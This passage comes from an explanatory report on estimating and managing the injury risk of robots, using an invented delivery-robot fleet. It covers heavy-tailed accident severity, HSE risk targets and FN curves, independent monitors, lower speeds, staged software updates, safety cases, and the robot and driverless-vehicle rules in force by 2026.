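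Williams and Yampolskiy also describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories. Any accident with a constant chance above zero will happen eventually, but this matters little in practice if the expected wait is much longer than the system's lifetime. The invented company's faulty update, at 1% a year, has a 95% chance of happening within 300 years but only an 8% chance within the eight years that the company might use this model of robot. However, the chance may not stay constant. A good record can make people complacent, and their habits drift from the written procedures until an unusual event requires them to follow those procedures exactly.

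This reconciliation is persuasive, but Perrow's theory gives no accident rate. Complexity and coupling also have no agreed unit of measurement, so their power to predict accidents is hard to test. For an estimate, the theory is mainly useful as a reason to distrust very low calculated probabilities. If a fault tree for a whole fleet gives one large accident in a million years, the chance that the tree has left something out is almost certainly greater than that.

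The research on high reliability is most useful for causes that develop slowly. Before people died, somebody already knew about the earlier pin failure abroad, the Boeing test pilot's slow reaction and the poor performance of the Patriot's identification system. An organisation that shared such warnings and acted on them might have prevented the accidents. But we know of these warnings because accidents followed. To find out how much a warning raises the chance of an accident, researchers would also have to count similar warnings that no accident followed, and there may be many.

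### When the average misleads

The example of the faulty update assumes that exactly 50 people are injured. A real faulty update could injure two people or 2,000, depending on how soon somebody notices. The severity of accidents is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size falls so slowly as size increases that a few huge accidents cause much of the total harm.

A common model for this is the Pareto distribution. If every accident hurts at least one person, and we ignore the fact that people come in whole numbers, the chance that an accident hurts more than x people is

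P = x^(−α)

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. For large accidents, this is the same kind of tail as in the curve fitted to near misses, with α equal to 1/ξ when the shape ξ is positive. The table shows how strongly α affects the results:

| α | People hurt in the median accident | Average people hurt per accident | Share of all injuries from the largest 1% of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 5% |
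| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% |

The median accident hardly changes, but the average rises more than sevenfold. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so the average of recorded accidents never converges to a fixed value as the record grows.

With α at 1.1, only one accident in about 160 hurts more than 100 people, but these accidents cause 63% of all injuries. A company that has recorded 100 accidents would have a 53% chance of having had none this large. It would then typically calculate an average of about four people hurt per accident, when the true average is 11, and nothing in its record would show the error.

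No real accident can hurt an unlimited number of people, so the true average is always finite. The analyst can estimate the maximum from the number of people within reach. A driverless bus with 50 passengers can hurt them and anyone it hits. If the invented fleet runs for ten hours before anybody stops it, its robots encounter up to 100,000 different people. That maximum is too high to be a useful prediction, but halving the time needed to stop the fleet would halve it.

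The choice of maximum can change the average a lot. If α is 1.1, excluding accidents that hurt more than 1,000 people gives an average of about 5.5, and excluding only those that hurt more than 100,000 gives about 7.5. An analyst should therefore report the average for several values of α and several maximums, along with the yearly chance of an accident that hurts more than 10, 100 or 1,000 people.

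## Use the estimates to decide on design and deployment

The invented company expects its robots to touch 180 people a year, put 2.2 in hospital and cause 0.021 fatal accidents. There is also a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that would injure about 50 people. To decide whether this is safe enough, the company needs a target to compare the figures with.

### Choose a target

A safety target can be a fixed limit, a comparison with careful people, or a duty to keep reducing the danger until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

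*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a policy document from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives fixed limits for one person's yearly chance of death. HSE regards a chance above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. Below 1 in a million, it usually requires further action only if a reasonably practicable improvement is available. Between these limits, the risk is tolerable only if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

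If 200,000 people share the fleet's 20 million encounters equally, each has about a 1 in 10 million chance of dying in a robot accident in a year, well below the lowest limit. But a street trader who meets robots 10,000 times a year has a chance of about 1 in 100,000, which is in the middle range. The company should therefore apply the limit to the people who meet its robots most often.

HSE concedes that the upper limits rarely affect decisions. In 1999/2000, British construction workers had a 1 in 21,438 chance of dying at work, far below the limit for workers. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, which is below even the lowest limit, but HSE still took action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks. A company whose robots hurt children could expect similar attention, even if the average risk from its robots was very low.

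A limit per robot-hour has a different weakness, which is that it ignores the size of the fleet. If the company expands from 1,000 robots to 10,000, its death rate per robot-hour stays the same while the number of deaths rises tenfold.

People usually compare driverless cars with human drivers. The draft United Nations rules require a car to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, which includes drunk drivers. If careful drivers have half as many serious crashes as average drivers, Waymo's upper limit of 13% of the average rate becomes 26% of the careful drivers' rate. Waymo would still meet the standard on serious crashes, but nobody has measured the rate for careful drivers.

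The obvious comparison for delivery robots is with human couriers, using injuries per parcel rather than per hour. The company also has to compare large accidents separately because, unlike bicycle couriers, its robots could all suddenly start making the same mistake. A fleet could therefore match the couriers' average injury rate and still be far more likely to hurt 50 people at once.

The third target depends on cost. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, explains how inspectors could apply it. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), an operator has to adopt a sensible measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It suggested that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit might rise from 1 for small risks to 10 for risks near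 the upper limit, but HSE said it was unclear how the ratio should rise.

For the invented fleet, halving all accidents would prevent about 0.01 deaths and 1.1 hospital injuries a year. If a hospital injury is valued at £200,000, the benefit is about £240,000 a year, or £240 per robot. At a ratio of 10, the company would have to spend up to £2,400 per robot. Many possible sensors cost between £240 and £2,400, so the choice of ratio could determine whether the company has to buy them.

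HSE combines fixed limits with the cost test. This is sensible because a cost test alone would permit any danger that is expensive enough to remove. HSE also expects operators to follow good practice, however low their estimates are. If good practice requires a guard on a moving part, the machine must have one even if it runs only briefly.

### One accident with 50 victims, or 50 accidents with one

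Under a limit on the number of fatal accidents per hour, one accident that kills 50 people counts once, while 50 accidents that kill one person each count 50 times. The limit is therefore stricter on the small accidents, although the same number of people die. Limits on one person's chance of death and cost tests based on expected deaths treat the two cases equally.

To limit large accidents directly, regulators use an FN curve, which is a frequency–severity curve that counts deaths. It shows how often accidents kill at least N people. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The withdrawn guidance extends this point into a line on which the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The table compares this line with an invented one that starts at the same frequency but falls with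 the square of the number of deaths:

| Deaths in one accident | Limit, HSE's point extended | Limit, steeper line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 50 or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 250,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in a million years |

The middle column allows a danger that always kills 50 people to occur a fiftieth as often as one that always kills one person, so both are allowed to cause the same number of deaths on average. The steeper line allows the danger that kills 50 to cause only a fiftieth as many deaths on average as the one that kills one.

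TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains that a starting point, a slope and any cut-off define such a line. Regulators disagree widely on these choices. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* reports that their upper limits differ by a factor of more than 100.

The invented fleet would have a fatal accident about once in 48 years, twice as often as the line allows. This doesn't settle whether the fleet is acceptable, because HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations. HSE based the criterion on industrial sites at Canvey Island, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable.

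The company also has to decide what counts as one accident. A faulty update could injure 50 people on 50 streets over ten hours. If the company records 50 separate accidents, the curve won't show a large one. It should record one event because all the injuries have the same cause. HSE similarly assesses an entire railway line for dangerous goods as a single activity. The company would need a second curve for injuries, since an FN curve includes only deaths.

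*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) discusses objections to such lines. An FN line is a poor way to choose between two designs because it can reject the one that causes fewer deaths. For example, if fleet X's only fatal accidents kill exactly 50 people and happen once in 4,000 years, it fails HSE's criterion, although it causes only 0.0125 deaths a year. Fleet Y, which has accidents of every size up to 50 deaths, each as frequent as the extended line allows, passes but causes about 0.045 deaths a year, more than three times as many.

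HSE's documents differ on whether large accidents should get extra weight in the cost test. *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that the judgment should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But the withdrawn guidance favours using expected deaths, because research had questioned giving large accidents explicit extra weight.

The argument against giving large accidents extra weight is that a death is just as bad for the victim whether or not 49 others die too, and money spent on preventing one large accident could save more people elsewhere. The argument for it is that large accidents can overwhelm hospitals and destroy confidence in a regulator. Caution also makes sense because the average of a heavy-tailed distribution is easy to underestimate. A reasonable compromise is to compare safety measures by expected deaths and set a separate limit on the risk of large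 accidents.

### Reduce dangerous encounters

In the formula for the accident rate, rᵢ is how often the robot meets each type of situation. Barriers and narrower operating conditions both reduce rᵢ.

The invented company could make its robots travel along the kerb instead of beside the buildings. If this turned half of the doorway encounters into ordinary ones, hospital injuries would fall from 2.2 to about 1.2 a year without reducing deliveries. The company should check what the robots would encounter at the kerb, such as people getting out of cars.

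A limit on operating conditions works only if the robot can tell when it has reached the limit. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose that a self-parking car should use current measurements of fog, light and its own speed to recalculate how reliable its obstacle detector is. They demonstrate the method on one parking system and do not measure its effect on accidents. A robot also needs a safe way to finish or stop when conditions change during a task, such as when rain starts halfway through a delivery.

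Fences keep people out of a factory robot's reach, but accident records do not show how many injuries they prevent, because the records rarely include how many hours robots ran with and without a fence. Fences help less during maintenance, when workers have to go inside them and when most of the American deaths happened.

### Reduce malfunctions with an independent monitor

An independent monitor reduces mᵢ, the chance that the robot as a whole malfunctions in a situation. Salako and Muhammad describe a common design for driverless cars in which the main software proposes a movement, a separate checker approves or rejects it, and a fallback system brings the car to a safer state after a rejection. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends safety systems that do not rely on machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional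 methods.

Adam and colleagues estimated the effect of a detection system on their strawberry robot, which has to notice people before they come within 3 metres of its ultraviolet light. They modelled three versions:

| Detection system | Chance of detecting a person at 3–7 metres | Chance beyond 7 metres | Reduction in injury risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or not working | 0% | 0% | None |
| Average | 70% | 40% | About 10 times |
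| High performance | 99% | 99% | About 100 times |

They also varied how cautious the people were, and found that awareness of the danger alone did not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This suggests that better sensors would help more than warnings. However, they assumed both the detection rates and the people's behaviour, so the results show what the model implies rather than what happens on farms.

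Suppose the invented company adds a monitor that catches nine out of ten malfunctions in time. Hospital injuries would fall from 2.2 to 0.22 a year. If the monitor instead misses 30% of the people whom the main software misses, injuries would fall only about threefold, to roughly 0.7 a year.

Needless stops can also injure people, for example by making a cyclist crash into the robot. The fleet has about 400 malfunctions a year, but if the monitor stops a robot needlessly in one encounter in 1,000, it will cause 20,000 needless stops a year. The company should count these injuries before it decides how sensitive to make the monitor.

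### Reduce the harm from each malfunction

Lower speed reduces hᵢ(s), the chance that a malfunction causes harm. Halving the invented robot's speed from 2 to 1 m/s cuts its kinetic energy from 120 to 30 joules and gives it more chance to stop in time. If the robot takes half a second to start braking and then slows by 2 m/s every second, it needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s but only 0.75 metres from 1 m/s.

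Reducing the robot's mass helps less than reducing its speed. Halving the mass from 60 to 30 kg halves the robot's kinetic energy, but if it hits a free-standing 15 kg child, the most energy that can go into deforming the child and the robot falls only from 24 to 20 joules. Halving the speed instead cuts that maximum to 6 joules. Reducing the mass helps more when the robot pins someone against a wall, because all its kinetic energy can then go into the impact.

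The best evidence for lowering a robot's speed comes from the car crashes, where a pedestrian's chance of death fell from 19% at 35 mph to 1% at 20 mph. But slowing down will not prevent every serious injury, because the dummies in the Swiss tests hit their heads about as hard when a slower robot knocked them over. Padding can reduce contact forces further.

If slower robots also take twice as long on every delivery, the fleet needs 4 million robot-hours a year to do the same work. At 10 encounters an hour, the robots would encounter people 40 million times a year instead of 20 million. Injuries would then fall only if the chance of injury in each encounter fell by more than half.

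A safe stop limits the harm after the robot detects a problem. For a delivery robot, this could mean pulling to the side of the pavement and braking. Stopping wherever it is isn't always safe, as with the Waymo that halted on a freeway.

Stopping the whole fleet quickly would prevent most of the injuries from a faulty update, but the stranded robots could delay ambulances. If the delays are like those in the earlier example, one false alarm a month would cause an average of 0.24 deaths a year, more than ten times the expected deaths from the robots' ordinary accidents. An emergency command should therefore send the robots to places where they do not block traffic.

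### Release updates in stages

Staged release limits how many robots can fail together. Under the assumptions used earlier, a faulty update injures an expected 50 people if all 1,000 robots run it for ten hours. Installing it on only 50 robots first reduces the expected number to 2.5.

This works only if the fault appears before the wider release. The faulty update would be easy to notice. It causes a malfunction in one encounter in 20, so 50 robots that meet 500 people an hour would malfunction about 25 times an hour instead of once in 100 hours. An error that appears in one encounter in 10,000 takes much longer to find. The robots need about 30,000 encounters, or 11 days at their usual pace, for a 95% chance that it appears at least once.

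Even a long trial can miss some errors. A summer trial, for example, will miss a fault that only snow triggers. The company should therefore run the 50 robots in different districts and simulate dates, weather and network failures that the trial is unlikely to include.

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) defend a gradual approach to the first deployment as well. Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first unit is already safe enough for the whole production run. They doubt that developers of self-driving cars can show this with feasible testing. They would allow deployment if the expected safety is acceptable, even though the real risk might be higher than expected, as long as the developer uses feedback from operation to reduce the uncertainty quickly.

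The condition is hard to meet because feedback about deaths arrives much more slowly than feedback about contacts, and the people in the first district bear the risk while the company learns. Koopman and Wagner's approach is therefore easier to justify for robots that cannot do much damage before somebody stops them.

Salako and Muhammad cite a method by Bishop and colleagues that ties the size of each stage to the evidence so far. A simple version uses the 3/n rule. After 100,000 hours without a serious injury, the upper limit on the rate is 30 serious injuries per million hours. If the company wants to expect at most 0.3 serious injuries in the next stage even at that rate, the stage can last 10,000 hours. Each further stage can add 10% to the total hours, so the company needs 32 stages to reach 2 million hours if no serious injury occurs.

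To expand faster, the company needs other evidence, such as tests or experience elsewhere. Experience elsewhere has limited value. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions raised confidence in the new conditions only from 84.4% to about 89.9%.

### Choose measures for both ends of the curve

The table shows each measure on its own, using invented figures. Halving the speed is assumed to halve the chance of injury, and the longer journey times are ignored.

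| Measure | Hospital injuries in an ordinary year | Injuries from a faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 50 |
| Halve encounters at doorways | 1.2 | 50 |
| Halve the speed | 1.1 | 25 |
| Add a monitor that catches 90% of malfunctions | 0.22 | 5 if it still works, 50 if the update disables it |
| Stop the fleet after one hour instead of ten | 2.2 | 5 |
| Try updates on 50 robots first | 2.2 | 2.5 |

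The monitor prevents about two injuries in an average year. Staged release prevents 47.5 injuries when an update is faulty, which happens in only 1% of years, so it prevents about 0.5 a year on average. Based on averages alone, a company would buy the monitor first. But it should also release updates in stages, because this costs little and is one of the few measures that reduce large accidents. It should also avoid updating the monitor and the main software at the same time.

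### Write a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a robot is safe enough for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the American law firm Sidley, gives a similar definition and describes the safety case as the basis of the new United Nations rules.

The argument starts with a claim that somebody can check. For the invented fleet, the claim could be that the robots will put no more than 1.5 people in hospital per million robot-hours on the approved pavements. The company then breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions that connect them. It should also list reasons the argument might be wrong, such as a type of situation missing from the survey, and explain how it has dealt with each.

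An estimate can go out of date, so every important number needs a trigger for revising it:

| Claim | Evidence | Trigger for revision |
|---|---|---|
| People step out of doorways in 1 encounter in 1,000 | Survey of 200,000 encounters | A new survey finds 1 in 500 |
| Robots touch about 15 people a month | Bumper data checked against video | 25 or more contacts in a month |
| 2% of the failures in a stopping channel have a shared cause | Repair records | Two double failures in a year |
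| Tests catch 23 of 24 dangerous errors in updates | Errors planted in trial versions | A dangerous error reaches any robot on the street |

The company can calculate how well a trigger works. If it expects 15 contacts a month and sets the trigger at 25, chance alone will produce a month that reaches the trigger about once in seven years. If the true rate doubles, the first month has an 84% chance of reaching it.

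The trigger for double failures works less well. The chance of two or more double failures in a year is 7% if the share with a common cause is 2%, and 80% if the share is 15%. Two in a year would therefore be good reason to doubt the 2% estimate, but a year with none would not confirm it.

Some events call for stopping the fleet before anyone revises the argument. Suppose all the robots work the same hours and normally touch a total of 0.09 people an hour. The company could stop the fleet whenever five different robots touch somebody within an hour. If contacts are independent, chance alone would trigger this rule about once in 2,200 years. The faulty update would trigger it within about two minutes. A street festival or a sudden change in the weather could also trigger it, so false alarms would happen more often than once in 2,200 years, but such events might justify a stop anyway.

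The company should set these limits before deployment, when stopping the robots does not yet threaten a delivery contract. It also has to name the person who can order a stop. The FAA had a forecast of about 15 more 737 MAX crashes and let the aircraft keep flying. With a written limit, it would at least have had to explain why that forecast was acceptable.

Revision depends on a detailed log. Salako and Muhammad recommend recording each decision with the software version, the sensor inputs and the operating conditions. Even with this log, a decision can be hard to judge. If a robot brakes and nobody gets hurt, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to work out what would have happened otherwise, using a model of how people would have moved.

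### What the rules require in numbers

By late 2026, none of the main rules for robots set a maximum number of injuries or deaths per hour.

| Rule | Status | Numbers it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Published | Limits on failures of safety functions and on contact with people, but no accident rate |
| ISO 25785-1, industrial robots that must balance actively | In preparation | None in force |
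| UL 4600, autonomous products such as driverless cars | Published | No pass mark for accidents |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | No accident rate |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | No single accident rate |

ISO 10218 comes closest to setting a numerical target because its performance levels correspond to ranges of failures per hour. But a robot can meet all these levels and still hurt people because its design is inadequate. ISO 25785-1 should eventually fill a gap in the standards for humanoids, which can fall over when a safety system cuts their power.

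UL 4600 lists what a safety case should address and leaves developers to justify their own target. This suits new technology, for which a suitable number may not exist, but the result then depends heavily on the skill and independence of whoever reviews the case.

The EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess the risks and meet essential safety requirements. ISO 10218 excludes robots in public places, so the invented company could not rely on that standard to show compliance and would need other evidence.

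The UN adopted its rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring them after deployment. *ADS* (2026), a summary on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, adds that manufacturers must test the vehicles in simulation, on tracks and in real traffic, and document a safety case.

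GlobalAutoRegs reports that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict tests with a pass mark. This avoids having to choose one number for every road, but the terms "unreasonable risk" and "competent and careful" leave much to each authority's judgment. Draft guidance includes thresholds for when a manufacturer would have to report a critical occurrence, but these don't set how many accidents are acceptable.

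UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected January 2027. The dates may differ because countries adopted the same rules under two separate agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China used, does not include this mutual recognition.

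The UN regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, so a 60 kg robot on a pavement falls outside it. The invented company can still use its method by writing a safety case, having an independent auditor check it, and reporting what happens after deployment. The company would have to agree with the city on an acceptable number of injuries that need hospital treatment.
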